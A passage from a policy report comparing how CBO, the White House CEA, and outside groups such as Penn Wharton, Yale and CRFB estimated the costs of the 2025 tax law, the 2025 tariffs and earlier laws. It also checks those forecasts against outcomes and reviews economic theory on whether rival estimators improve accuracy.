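The Senate's draft made the write-offs for equipment and research permanent. The Tax Foundation put the draft's conventional cost at $4,695 billion, or $688 billion more than the House version. The foundation's estimate of the long-run gain in GDP rose from 0.8 to 1.2 percent, but the ten-year feedback rose only from $895 billion to $905 billion, presumably because much of the extra output would arrive after the budget window. Comparing a House estimate with a Senate estimate can therefore be seriously misleading about cost, but the difference between the bills hardly affects the feedback.

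### How CBO built its estimate of the final law

President Trump signed the bill on July 4, 2025. CBO published a dynamic estimate of the law in February 2026 and described its approach in *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026).

For the first few years, the estimate depends mainly on how much more people spend. CBO assumes that some households live hand to mouth and spend every extra dollar in the year they receive it. Other households, which can save and borrow, spend only two cents of each dollar added to their lifetime income. CBO estimates that 95 percent of the poorest tenth of households live hand to mouth, compared with 8 percent of the richest tenth.

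Suppose a policy takes $100 from every household this year and gives back $104 next year. The two amounts are worth the same today at CBO's 4 percent discount rate. Average spending this year would fall by about $95 in the poorest tenth and about $8 in the richest. For most of the law's changes to household resources, CBO's method implied that people would spend 32 to 51 cents of each dollar, depending on the year.

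Higher spending raises output temporarily. In CBO's central estimate, an extra dollar of demand adds $1.15 to output over four quarters. The Federal Reserve then keeps interest rates higher in response to higher inflation and lower unemployment, and output falls below what it would otherwise have been. After eight quarters the cumulative gain has fallen to 50 cents, and there are no further effects.

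CBO relied entirely on this short-term model for 2025 and 2026. It gave the model a weight of 75 percent for 2027, 50 percent for 2028 and 25 percent for 2029, and gave the remaining weight to a model of long-run growth. The long-run model combines capital and labor using the same kind of formula as the Tax Foundation. Capital has a weight of 0.4, so 1 percent more hours of work raises output by about 0.6 percent.

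To find out how the law would change hours and investment, CBO worked through it provision by provision:

- Lower tax rates make work more rewarding, and CBO expected people to respond gradually over three years.
- For people who lose Medicaid, CBO started from studies suggesting that they work about 2 percent more. It expected slightly less than 4 percent from people newly subject to work requirements for food assistance.
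- Tighter student-loan rules lead some people to skip college. They work more now but earn about 10 percent less for each year of college they miss.
- Immigration enforcement reduces the number of workers.
- Immediate write-offs for equipment make investment cheaper.

Government borrowing works against these gains. For each percentage point that the debt rises relative to GDP, CBO expects the ten-year Treasury rate to rise by almost 0.02 points in the long run, which reduces private investment by almost 0.1 percent a year. Lower investment reduces output, which changes the debt ratio and interest rates again. CBO repeats the calculation until further rounds make little difference.

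The result was an economy 0.7 percent larger on average over the decade, according to CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*. Growth would reduce deficits before interest by $280 billion through 2034, but higher interest rates would cost $405 billion. The economic effects would therefore add $125 billion to the conventional cost of $4.1 trillion, which already included ordinary interest on the new debt. The total was $4.2 trillion through 2034. Most news reports used $4.7 trillion, which comes from the same forecast but covers 2026 to 2035.

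The gain from growth was more than three times the $85 billion that CBO had estimated for the House bill. The permanent write-offs probably explain part of the increase. Between the two estimates, CBO also changed how it models the effect of interest rates on investment. CBO says it is particularly unsure about work requirements, auctions of radio spectrum, and how states will adjust their budgets.

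The Tax Foundation and Yale disagreed more about the enacted law than about the House bill. CRFB reports that the Tax Foundation expected feedback from the law to save $1 trillion, while Yale expected it to add $1.6 trillion with interest. The gap grew from about $1.8 trillion to $2.6 trillion.

### The Council of Economic Advisers

The White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) published much more optimistic estimates than anyone else. In *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), it estimated that the Senate's draft of the bill would make GDP 4.6 to 4.9 percent higher within four years. It expected the extra growth from the tax provisions to reduce deficits by $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion over ten years. *CEA's Fantastical Economic Assumptions*, from CRFB, puts the other estimates of GDP in 2028 at 0.1 to 1.3 percent above the baseline.

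CRFB also says CEA's feedback was more than 50 times the average outside estimate, but that comparison is worth little because the outside estimates include both large savings and large costs, which nearly cancel out and leave an average of only about $41 billion. The Tax Foundation's $905 billion for the Senate's draft is a fairer comparison, and CEA's figure is about two and a half times as large.

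CEA's estimate for business taxes was fairly ordinary. It starts from the user cost of capital, the return before tax that an investment must earn to be worth making:

*user cost = (r + d) × (1 − t × z) / (1 − t),*

where r is the interest rate, d is depreciation, t is the tax rate and z is the share of the purchase price that a company can deduct, in present value. The White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026), which contains CEA's later analysis of the enacted law, gives an example. If corporations face a combined tax rate of 25.3 percent and immediate write-offs raise z from 0.85 to 1, the user cost falls by 4.8 percent. CEA assumes that investment rises by the same percentage. CBO's figures for the effect of interest rates imply a response about 70 percent as strong, so the two are not very far apart. CEA estimated that all the law's business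 provisions together would raise GDP by 0.4 to 0.6 percent after four years and by 0.7 to 1.0 percent after ten.

The individual tax cuts account for most of the gap. McBride calculates that extra consumer spending makes up about half of CEA's short-run effect. CEA assumes that households spend 40 cents of each extra dollar, which is in the middle of CBO's range. But the effect of extra demand fades quickly in CBO's model, and by 2028 that model has only half the weight. CEA's estimate still includes a large boost from consumer spending in 2028.

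CEA also left out parts of the bill. McBride points out that it ignored limits on tax credits for health insurance and green energy, which reduce the net individual tax cut by about 10 percent, and spending cuts that shrink the stimulus by about another 20 percent. It also ignored new limits on deductions for mortgage interest and for state and local taxes, which the Tax Foundation found to be a large drag on work and housing investment. CRFB adds that CEA ignored the harm from rising debt.

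In the Brookings version of *Don't Expect Much Growth From The One Big, Beautiful Bill*, Gale and Pomerleau similarly object that CEA counted a lower tax on multinational companies' foreign profits as an incentive to invest in the United States, although it does not change the cost of investing there.

The omissions McBride measures are too small to explain the whole difference between the estimates. Taking 30 percent off the consumer stimulus would lower CEA's short-run estimate by only about 0.7 percentage points, to roughly 4 percent.

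CEA also expected a much worse economy without the bill than CBO did. Its *Ramifications of Not Passing The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) warned that if the 2017 tax cuts expired, GDP would contract by up to 4 percent over four years and up to 6.1 million jobs would disappear. CBO also assumed in its baseline that the tax cuts would expire, but it projected average growth of 1.8 percent a year. Most of the growth that CEA attributed to the bill therefore came from avoiding the recession it expected otherwise. Because Congress passed the bill, nobody can observe whether that recession would have happened.

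CEA defends its numbers mainly by pointing to the 2017 tax law. *Preserving and Expanding Low Tax Rates to Create American Economic Prosperity* (2025) says that CEA used an extended version of the method that produced "very accurate forecasts" for that law. The White House adds that growth after 2017 was faster than CBO and the Federal Reserve had forecast, and that revenue in 2024, adjusted for inflation, matched what CBO had projected without the tax cut. It also calls CEA's estimate of the consumer stimulus cautious, because studies that directly measure the effect of tax cuts usually find a larger one.

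An economy can beat a forecast for reasons unrelated to tax law. Even if the 2017 forecasts were accurate because the model behind them was sound, they lend little support to the disputed part of the 2025 estimate. The White House credits their accuracy to the user-cost model, which covers business taxes, while most of the disputed growth comes from individual tax cuts.

CEA also ran a second, more sophisticated model, which produced similar results. But CEA set that model to respond to the user cost about as strongly as the first does, so the two were likely to agree. The second model also covers only business taxes.

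### Facts, theory and the question asked

Many of the largest differences between the totals arose because the estimators were answering different questions. Including interest and assuming that a temporary tax cut will last each changed the total by more than $1 trillion. Evidence about the economy could not settle whether a score should do either.

The choice of baseline moved the estimate even further. CEA's *The One Big Beautiful Chart Book* (2025) claims that the bill, with the growth it "helps unleash", would cut deficits by $755 billion measured against CBO's baseline and by $4.52 trillion against current policy. The difference of almost $3.8 trillion involves no disagreement about the economy. Russell Vought, the President's budget director, argued for the current-policy baseline in a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, objecting to a projection in which "spending is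 eternal, and tax relief sunsets". His objection is about fairness, so a better model could not resolve it.

The dispute over crowding out is about economic theory. Whether taxpayers plan ahead for what Congress will do is also partly a theoretical question, and it may have mattered more than debt in the first decade. CEA's claim that letting the tax cuts expire would have caused a recession is partly theoretical too, because it depends on how quickly the economy and the Federal Reserve would have adjusted.

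Other disagreements are about facts that researchers can try to measure, such as how much interest rates rise with debt, how strongly investment responds to its cost, and how many people work more after losing Medicaid. The gaps are moderate on the two that are easiest to compare. Yale estimates an increase in interest rates about twice as large as CBO's, and CEA's estimate of the investment response is about 1.4 times the one implied by CBO's figures.

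The complaints about what CEA left out are also factual, and they are the easiest to check. For example, checking whether the bill limited the mortgage interest deduction doesn't require an economic model.

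## How accurate have the rival estimates been?

Nobody can check most of budget estimators' forecasts, because most of the bills that CBO and JCT score never become law in any form. The House's 2025 tax and spending bill did become law, but the Senate rewrote it first, so the six dynamic estimates of the House version can never be compared with an outcome.

### Why accuracy is hard to judge

Even when a bill becomes law, its score is hard to check, because the score compares the budget with the law to the budget without it, and only the first can be observed. JCT expected economic growth to recover about a quarter of the 2017 tax law's cost over ten years, an amount equal to around 1 percent of federal revenue in that period. Confirming that estimate would require separating an effect of that size from the effects of a pandemic, several trillion dollars of relief spending and the fastest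 inflation in forty years. For the same reason, the White House's comparison of 2024 revenue with CBO's old projection can't show which estimator best predicted the law's effect.

Some effects of a law cannot be measured even with detailed records. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 (ACA) opened Medicaid to more people and subsidized private insurance. It also prompted some people who were already eligible for Medicaid to enroll. In a review of its own forecasts, CBO explains that nobody can tell which previously eligible enrollees would have joined without the law. The review therefore concentrates on subsidies that appear separately in government data and does not test CBO's 2010 forecast that the law as a whole would reduce the deficit.

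A forecast can also miss for reasons unrelated to the policy. Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at 40* (2015) compares several of CBO's older health scores with what happened. In some cases CBO clearly underestimated the effect of a reform. In others the error seems to have come from the baseline, because health spending was already rising more slowly than CBO had expected.

Finally, courts, agencies and later Congresses change policies after estimators have scored them. This happened repeatedly with the 2025 tariffs. They are otherwise the best recent test of the rival estimators, because the Treasury reports customs duties separately every month and several groups published forecasts before most of the money came in.

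### What the estimators expected from the tariffs

President Trump imposed the tariffs by executive order, so there was no bill for CBO and JCT to score. The outside groups published their estimates within days of his announcement on April 2, 2025, about two months before CBO did.

The White House made the most optimistic forecast. On April 6, its trade adviser Peter Navarro said the tariffs would raise $600 billion to $700 billion a year, or $6 trillion to $7 trillion over ten years. According to FactCheck.org's *Independent Analyses Contradict Navarro’s $6 Trillion-Plus Tariff Revenue Estimate* (2025), the White House did not explain the figure when asked. Howard Gleckman of the Tax Policy Center guessed that Navarro had multiplied $3.3 trillion of imported goods by an average tariff of 20 percent, which gives $660 billion.

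That calculation leaves out two things. People buy fewer imports when tariffs make them more expensive. Tariffs also reduce profits and wages, so the government collects less in income and payroll taxes. Estimators usually subtract this loss, called the offset, from the revenue they report.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *10-Year Tariff Revenue Projection as of June 10, 2025* (2025) shows the effect of both. If nobody changed their behavior, the tariffs then in place would raise $487 billion in 2026 on $2,530 billion of imports, an average rate of about 19 percent. Penn Wharton expected imports to fall to $2,223 billion, which would yield $428 billion at the same average rate. Its final estimate was lower still, at $294 billion, because of the offset and presumably also because imports would fall most where tariffs were highest.

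The tariffs changed every few weeks, so an estimate means little without the schedule it assumed. The table gives conventional estimates. Those for April 2 come from FactCheck.org and CRFB's *How Much Will Trump’s New Tariffs Raise?* (2025). Penn Wharton's April 8 figure comes from *The Economic Effects of President Trump’s Tariffs* (Boller, Carmody and colleagues, 2025). The two estimates that follow the President's April 9 pause come from *Trump’s Latest Tariffs Would Raise Half His Previous Version, TPC Finds* (Gleckman, 2025) and Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Tariff Revenue Simulator* (2025). The later estimates, except Penn Wharton's June figure, come from CRFB's *Tariffs Are Generating Meaningful New Revenue* and *CBO’s New Projections Show $1 Trillion Less in Tariff Savings* (2025).

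| Tariffs assumed | Estimator | Years | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced through April 2 | Tax Foundation | Ten years | $2.9 trillion |
| Announced through April 2 | CRFB | 2025–2034 | $3.0 trillion |
| Announced through April 2 | Budget Lab at Yale | 2026–2035 | $3.1 trillion |
| Announced through April 2 | Tax Policy Center | 2026–2035 | $3.3 trillion |
| In effect on April 8 | Penn Wharton | 2025–2034 | $5.2 trillion |
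| After the April 9 pause | Tax Policy Center | 2026–2035 | $1.7 trillion |
| After the April 9 pause | Penn Wharton | Ten years | $2.9 trillion |
| In effect on May 13 | CBO | Through 2035 | $2.5 trillion |
| In place on June 10 | Penn Wharton | 2026–2035 | $2.6 trillion |
| Summer 2025, with 125 percent on China | Tax Foundation | 2025–2034 | $2.3 trillion |
| Summer 2025 | Budget Lab at Yale | Ten years | $2.7 trillion |
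| Announced through August 7 | CRFB | 2025–2034 | $2.8 trillion |
| As of August 22 | CBO | 2025–2035 | $3.3 trillion |
| Late 2025 | CBO | Through 2035 | $2.5 trillion |

Four groups agreed closely about the April 2 tariffs, although Yale counted the effects of foreign retaliation up to that point and the Tax Policy Center did not. Penn Wharton's $5.2 trillion is much higher partly because Boller and colleagues set the offset to zero and left the lost income taxes to their model of the whole economy. Penn Wharton's figure for 2026 alone was $570 billion, close to the low end of Navarro's range. (FactCheck.org quotes $4.6 trillion from Penn Wharton for the tariffs before the pause, which Kent Smetters described as "partially dynamic".)

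The pause cut the Tax Policy Center's estimate almost in half. The center assumed that the suspended tariffs would never return and that a 10 percent tariff on most imports and a 145 percent tariff on Chinese goods would be permanent. Penn Wharton made similar assumptions and still expected $1.2 trillion more. With a 145 percent tariff, revenue depends heavily on how much trade with China continues. CRFB attributes the Tax Foundation's low summer figure mainly to a 125 percent tariff on China, which it considers high enough to reduce revenue.

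### What the tariffs raised

Customs duties brought in about $7 billion a month before the new tariffs. Between June 2025 and February 2026, they brought in $27 billion to $31 billion a month, according to IBTimes UK's *US Tariff Revenue Turns Negative as Billions in Refunds Flow to Importers* (2026). CRFB's *Tariff Revenue Soars in FY 2025 Amid Legal Uncertainty* puts the total for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, at $195 billion. Duties brought in another $190 billion in the first seven months of fiscal year 2026, compared with $59 billion a year earlier, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026).

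Reason's *Peter Navarro Promised $700 Billion in Tariff Revenue* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, calculates that the tariffs raised about $240 billion more in their first year than customs duties had raised the year before. That is little more than a third of Navarro's claim. The comparison is a bit unfair to him, since he was talking about the April 2 tariffs and the President suspended many of them three days later. But the tariffs of August 2025 were also high, and CRFB expected them to average about 17 percent. At that rate, Navarro's method would have given about $560 billion a year on $3.3 trillion of imports. Customs duties of all kinds peaked at an annual rate of $320 billion to $370 billion.

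CRFB's own forecast was also too high. In August 2025, CRFB expected duties to climb from $25 billion a month to between $40 billion and $50 billion before declining somewhat, but they reached about $31 billion. The forecast had only about six months to come true before the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs the following February, but collections in that time showed little sign of reaching the predicted range.

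The main reason seems to be that importers paid less than the announced rates. The Budget Lab at Yale calculated an effective tariff rate of 9.9 percent just before the Supreme Court's ruling, according to Devdiscourse's *Trump's tariff refunds may total up to $182 billion, estimates find* (2026). On $3.3 trillion of imports, that rate gives about $330 billion a year, close to what the Treasury was collecting.

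CBO found much the same problem in its own work. When it cut its estimate from $3.3 trillion to $2.5 trillion in late 2025, it attributed only a third of the change to new policy, such as lower tariffs on China. The rest came from better methods and data. CBO had underestimated how many Canadian and Mexican goods qualified for low or zero rates under the North American trade agreement, and overestimated the value of the steel and aluminum in products that face a tariff on their metal content. It had also assumed that foreign exporters would absorb none of the tariff, and now assumed that they would absorb 5 percent. (A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported by IBTimes UK, put the share that Americans paid at about 90 percent, so even 5 percent may be low.)

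CRFB could not have caught these mistakes for CBO, because its own estimate was very close to CBO's. With only the policy changes, CBO's figure would have been about $3.0 trillion, which CRFB described as in line with its own estimates. CRFB then said it would update its model to reflect CBO's new methods. This is an example of correlated error, in which several estimators tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same question. CRFB based its estimates mainly on data from CBO and the Census Bureau, so its agreement with CBO was weak evidence that either was right.

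Penn Wharton's forecast of $294 billion for 2026 is harder to judge because its table does not separate new revenue from the roughly $80 billion that older tariffs already raised. At the peak, new tariffs were adding between $240 billion and $290 billion a year to customs duties. If the offset reduced that by a quarter, the net gain was roughly $180 billion to $215 billion. The forecast was therefore much too high if it counts only new revenue, but about right if it also includes revenue from the older tariffs.

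The Tax Policy Center's forecast for the rest of 2025 after the pause was $125 billion, net of the offset. Yale later found that customs revenue in 2025 was about $175 billion above its recent average, adjusted for inflation. Subtracting an offset of a quarter leaves about $130 billion. The center's forecast was very close, though some of this must be luck, because it assumed a 145 percent tariff on China all year and the rate on most Chinese goods was 30 percent by mid-May.

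The forecasts of economic damage differed much more than the forecasts of revenue. Penn Wharton expected the April 8 tariffs to reduce GDP by about 6 percent in the long run. The Tax Foundation expected a loss of 0.8 percent and CRFB 0.6 percent, on slightly different schedules. The tariffs lasted less than a year, so nobody will learn which forecast was closest.

### The Supreme Court's ruling and the refunds

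On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most of the new tariffs, did not authorize them. CBO's budget forecast from earlier that month had assumed the tariffs would continue. By August, CBO expected customs revenue for 2026 to fall $250 billion short of that forecast and the deficit to reach $2.1 trillion instead of $1.9 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

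More than half of the shortfall came from refunds. The government collected $317.8 billion in duties in fiscal year 2026 and paid back $144.6 billion, according to Baranovsky (2026), in *Charted*, citing the Treasury's final statement for the year. That left $173.2 billion, 11 percent less than the year before, even though gross collections had risen by 57 percent. Comparing CBO's forecast with net revenue would therefore overstate how badly CBO misjudged the tariffs, because most of the gap came from a court decision.

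CRFB was more useful on the legal risk. In August 2025, after a lower court ruled against the tariffs, it published a second estimate that assumed the ruling would stand. That estimate put revenue through 2034 at about $800 billion instead of $2.8 trillion.

After the Supreme Court's decision, CBO and CRFB both estimated that the government would lose $1.6 trillion through 2036, before any refunds. CRFB's *How Much Will Trump's New 10% (or 15%) Tariffs Raise?* (2026) notes that the estimates match, but that CRFB had used CBO's newly released tariff model. CRFB's previous, rougher estimate was $1.9 trillion, including refunds.

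CRFB also made a short-term forecast that held up fairly well. The administration had replaced the illegal tariffs with a temporary 10 percent tariff, and CRFB expected the change to cost about $30 billion over five months, or $6 billion a month. From April onward, gross collections were $22 billion to $25 billion a month, about $5 billion or $6 billion lower than before. CRFB's figure subtracts the offset and the Treasury's does not, so the match is less close than it appears. The temporary tariff expired in July, and the administration replaced it with another set of tariffs.

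The refund estimates allow the cleanest comparison between two outside groups, because both were estimating an amount the government had already collected. Customs and Border Protection had last reported collecting $133.5 billion through December 14, 2025. The estimators had to work out how much importers had paid by late February.

Penn Wharton's initial estimate was up to $175 billion, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates $175 billion in government refunds* (2026). Penn Wharton later gave Reuters two figures, which Devdiscourse republished. The higher one, $182 billion, came from a model that applies tariff rates to about 11,000 categories of goods from 233 countries. For the other, $177 billion, Penn Wharton calculated the emergency tariffs' share of customs receipts through December 14 and assumed it stayed the same. Yale projected the agency's own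 total forward to February 19 and got $168 billion.

The government later put the amount at roughly $166 billion (Avcioglu, 2026, *Trump administration certifies nearly $100B in tariff refunds after court rulings*). Yale's estimate was about 1 percent too high, and Penn Wharton's two later estimates were 7 and 10 percent too high.

All three figures were good estimates, but they are weak evidence of forecasting skill. Four fifths of the money was already in the December total, so Yale only had to predict the last $32 billion or so, and it predicted $34 billion. Penn Wharton's $177 billion implies about $43 billion for the same period, a third too high. Its detailed model deserves more credit than the 10 percent error suggests, because it built up the whole amount from trade data rather than extending the official count.

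That $166 billion is also what importers paid, and they may get back a different amount. By the end of July 2026, Customs had certified nearly $100 billion of refunds and accepted claims worth almost $129 billion. Some businesses were still in court over obstacles to getting refunds.

### Health insurance under the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act (ACA) is an older test with more forecasters. In 2010, several organizations predicted how many people would buy insurance through the law's new marketplaces, or exchanges. *Downgrading the Affordable Care Act* (Blase 2015), a critical study from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, collected their forecasts.

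| Forecast made in 2010 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 8.0 million | 13.0 million | 21.0 million |
| Actuary of the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency (CMS) | 16.9 million | 18.6 million | 24.8 million |
| RAND Corporation | 16.0 million | 24.0 million | 27.0 million |

The Urban Institute, which modeled the law as if it were already in full effect, expected 23.1 million.

About 6 million people enrolled in 2014. CBO's forecast was a third too high, while RAND and the CMS actuary had predicted well over twice the true number. But all the forecasters were far off for 2016. By late 2015, the government expected roughly 10 million fewer people that year than the original forecasts had implied. CBO's original forecast for 2016 was only a little below the others, so it probably did well at first because it expected enrollment to build up slowly. It raised its 2016 forecast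 to 23 million in 2012, after the Supreme Court let states refuse to expand Medicaid.

Blase argues that the forecasters all wrongly expected the penalty for going without insurance to push many healthy, middle-income people into the marketplaces. Most of those who did not qualify for large subsidies stayed out. If he is right, a fifth forecaster with the same belief would not have helped. The forecasters also overestimated prices. CBO expected a typical marketplace plan to cost $4,700 in 2014 and the Urban Institute expected $4,618, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CBO's Affordable Care Act predictions 'reasonably accurate'*. The actual figure was $3,800.

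Forecasts of Medicaid enrollment were too low. *The CBO's Crystal Ball* (Glied, Arora and Solis-Roman, 2015) found that CBO overestimated marketplace enrollment by 30 percent and underestimated Medicaid enrollment by about 14 percent. CBO and the Urban Institute came closest on Medicaid. Glied and colleagues also calculated that CBO's marketplace error would have fallen to 18 percent if it had correctly predicted incomes and health care prices, so a good part of the error was unrelated to how people respond to insurance subsidies.

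The two errors partly canceled out, so CBO's forecast of total coverage looks better than its components. In 2010, CBO and JCT predicted that 92 percent of people under 65 would have insurance in 2016. In 2013 they lowered the forecast to 89 percent. The actual share in 2016 was 90 percent, up from 83 percent in 2013.

Politicians and journalists have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. In 2017, Tom Price, President Trump's health secretary, said that CBO had been wrong about the ACA's effect on both cost and coverage. WBIR, a Tennessee television station, replied that CBO had predicted an uninsured rate of 11 percent for 2016 and that the actual rate was 10.3 percent. But 11 percent matches CBO's 2013 forecast, made after the Supreme Court's decision. The original forecast was 7.6 percent, according to CBPP, a left-leaning budget think tank. CBPP argues that this forecast was good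 too, given that it assumed every state would expand Medicaid. After adjustment for the states that refused, uninsured rates fell almost 90 percent as much as CBO had predicted. The adjustment is reasonable because CBO scored the law before the Court changed it.

CBO's record on cost is weaker. CBO reviewed its forecasts for the subsidies that can be isolated in government data and found that the 2010 forecast was 14 percent too high for 2014 and 2015 combined and 43 percent too high for 2016. The 2013 forecast was 14 percent too low for 2014 and 2015 combined and 29 percent too high for 2016.

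CBO also compared its forecasts with those of the CMS actuary, RAND and the Lewin Group, a consulting firm. CBO's were much more accurate for 2014 and 2015, and about as accurate as the others' average for 2016. CBO was judging its own work, and it had to estimate part of the outcome itself because the other organizations had forecast a broader set of costs. But Glied and colleagues, writing for the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, also found CBO more accurate than many other prominent forecasters.

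### The clean-vehicle credits of 2022

CBO did much worse on the tax credits for electric vehicles in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The law removed a limit on how many of each manufacturer's cars could qualify. The official estimate of the clean-vehicle credits' cost was about $14 billion over ten years. Later estimates were around $200 billion from CBO and $400 billion from Penn Wharton, according to National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO’s Estimates*. The foundation campaigns for lower taxes and so has a motive to highlight CBO's errors, but that motive would not easily explain a fourteenfold increase in CBO's own numbers.

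Part of the increase came from a Treasury decision that let more leased vehicles qualify. An estimator working from the bill's text could easily have missed this. The foundation doesn't say how much of the increase the decision explains.

Penn Wharton's $400 billion figure was a follow-up estimate, published after Congress had voted. By then there was new information about how the credits would work, which CBO also used when it raised its own estimate. The figure therefore doesn't show that outsiders saw the problem when CBO did not, though it is sometimes taken that way. A warning would have counted as a success for rival estimators only if it had come in the summer of 2022, while members could still rewrite the provision.

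The two later estimates also differ by a factor of two. Nobody will find out which was more accurate, because the 2025 act repealed the credits before the end of the ten years that all three forecasts covered.

### Who keeps the record?

No one appears to keep a public record that scores every estimator's forecasts against outcomes. CBO regularly publishes reviews of its baseline and occasionally of its estimates for a particular law, as it did with the ACA. The outside groups revise their estimates when policies change, but a revised estimate doesn't show whether the old one was accurate. Reason's writer could remind readers in 2026 of an earlier prediction that the tariffs would raise less than $300 billion a year, but a writer whose forecast had failed would have had little reason to mention it.

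As a partial remedy, Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky has proposed the CBO Scoring Accountability Act, which would require CBO to publish follow-up studies of major laws and to explain any outcome that differs from its estimate by more than 10 percent. Federal agencies would have to supply the data. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation supports the bill but concedes that such reviews may be difficult because so many things affect a law's eventual cost.

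The bill would cover only CBO, and the outside estimators would still choose which forecasts to revisit. A record that included them would need to list the assumptions behind each number. Penn Wharton's $5.2 trillion and the Tax Policy Center's $1.7 trillion, for example, are both estimates of President Trump's tariffs from April 2025. Nobody could score either one fairly without knowing the tariff schedule, the years covered and the treatment of income taxes.

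## Does rivalry make estimators more accurate or more compliant?

Estimators may lose little when their forecasts fail, because nobody seems to keep a public record of how they did. Rivals could provide some accountability by exposing each other's mistakes. But rivalry also gives politicians a choice of estimators, and an estimator who wants attention or money may try to please them. Economists have built models in which competition reveals the truth and others in which it corrupts the experts. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about who pays the experts and who listens to them.

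### When rivals bring out the truth

Suppose a bill's sponsor knows what the bill will cost, while a committee knows only that the cost is between $1 billion and $10 billion. The sponsor can prove the true cost or stay vague, but can't fake a proof. A sponsor with a $1 billion bill will prove its cost. The committee should then suspect that anyone who stays vague has a more expensive bill, so a sponsor with a $2 billion bill will want to prove its cost too. The same reasoning applies to every higher cost. A suspicious enough committee therefore learns the true cost from a single biased source.

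*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that competition may be unnecessary in such cases if the decision-maker is sophisticated and understands both the issue and what the source wants. A more trusting committee might believe a vague figure such as "a few billion". A second supporter of the bill would be vague in the same way. Adding an opponent who knows the cost would help, because the opponent gains by correcting any figure that is too low and the sponsor gains by correcting any that is too high.

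Rivalry can therefore protect even a naive decision-maker, but only if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed or the decision-maker is trying to advance the rivals' own welfare. Otherwise, Milgrom and Roberts found, the decision-maker needs both competing advisers and skepticism toward them. The rivals must also be able to prove what they report, which budget estimators can only partly do. Anyone can point to a bill's text to show that it limits the mortgage interest deduction, but nobody could prove in 2025 how government borrowing would affect investment by 2054.

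Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, studied rivals who start with no private knowledge and choose what information to produce. They found that competition can increase or reduce how much the rivals reveal. Rivals are sure to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded only if, roughly speaking, each can add whatever it likes to what the others have revealed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, gave every rival this freedom and found that they tend to reveal more as competition increases.

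The unofficial estimators do not have this freedom, because they can't use the confidential tax returns behind JCT's scores. A think tank that suspects an error in JCT's estimate may be unable to run the one test that would confirm the error or rule it out.

In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye (*Competition in Persuasion*, 2021) compared a single persuader with two who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two revealed more in total than the single persuader, and the person they were trying to persuade earned more. But they still held some information back, contrary to the theory.

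### When rivals compete to please

Companies that sell bonds usually pay a credit rating agency to grade how likely they are to repay. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modeled a market in which the company sees its proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. Some investors in the model understand this arrangement, and others take every published rating at face value.

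Companies that hide bad ratings can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose half of all bonds are good and half are bad, and each agency judges a bond correctly 80 percent of the time. With one agency, 20 percent of the bonds that receive a good rating are bad. With two agencies whose errors are independent, a bad bond has a 36 percent chance of getting at least one good rating. If companies publish only good ratings, 27 percent of the bonds with a published rating are bad. With three such agencies, 33 percent are bad.

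If companies had to publish every rating, the second agency would be a great help. Only 6 percent of the bonds with two good ratings would be bad. (This depends on the agencies making independent errors. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 20 percent.)

In this report, estimate shopping means choosing, from several estimators or certifiers, the one expected to give the answer one wants. It requires only that the available answers differ and that the person choosing can ignore the others, so it can happen even if nobody lies.

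The agencies in the model can also inflate their ratings, which earns them a fee now but damages their reputation if the bond later defaults. They are most tempted to do this in a boom, when defaults are rare and more investors are trusting. Bolton and colleagues found that a market with two agencies was less efficient than a monopoly under a broad range of assumptions. When they added a second period, so that an agency's reputation affected its future profits, the monopoly was always more efficient.

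The ratings result depends on companies being able to hide bad ratings and on some investors not noticing, so it is not a general argument for monopoly. In an earlier model by the same economists, competition made banks less likely to oversell their products, because each bank wanted to distinguish its products from its rivals'.

Bolton and colleagues propose making companies pay before they see the rating, so that agencies would have no reason to inflate it. Companies could still hide bad ratings, so they would also require agencies to disclose every rating. They warn that an agency that gets paid regardless may put less effort into being accurate, and suggest that regulators also oversee the agencies' methods.

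### OMB after CBO arrived

Congress created CBO partly to give OMB a competitor. Krause and Douglas (2006), in *Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis?*, found that OMB's fiscal projections did not improve after CBO's creation and in many respects got worse. They also found that the agencies share public and private information and produce work of similar quality. Sharing information probably makes both better informed, but it also makes them more likely to miss the same things.

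These results count against the simple idea that an agency will forecast better once it has a competitor. They do not show that CBO made OMB worse, because there is only one OMB and it is hard to separate the effect of CBO's arrival from everything else that changed after the mid-1970s.

Engstrom and Kernell (1999), in *Serving Competing Principals*, asked whether OMB and CBO each favor the politicians they work for. They compared the two agencies' estimates of the president's budget proposals from 1978 to 1999. They related the absolute size of each year's gap to party control, adjusting for the size of the economy. The table shows, in billions of 1992 dollars, how much wider the gap was under divided control than when one party held the White House and both chambers of Congress.

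| Estimate of the president's budget | President's opponents held both chambers | Each party held one chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 20.3 wider | 8.8 wider |
| Revenue | 4.7 wider | 1.3 narrower |
| Deficit | 24.1 wider | 7.6 wider |

Only the increases of $20.3 billion and $24.1 billion are statistically significant, and barely so. With 22 years of data, the true size of either increase could plausibly be close to zero or above $40 billion. Party control and the size of the economy together explain less than a tenth of the variation in the gap.

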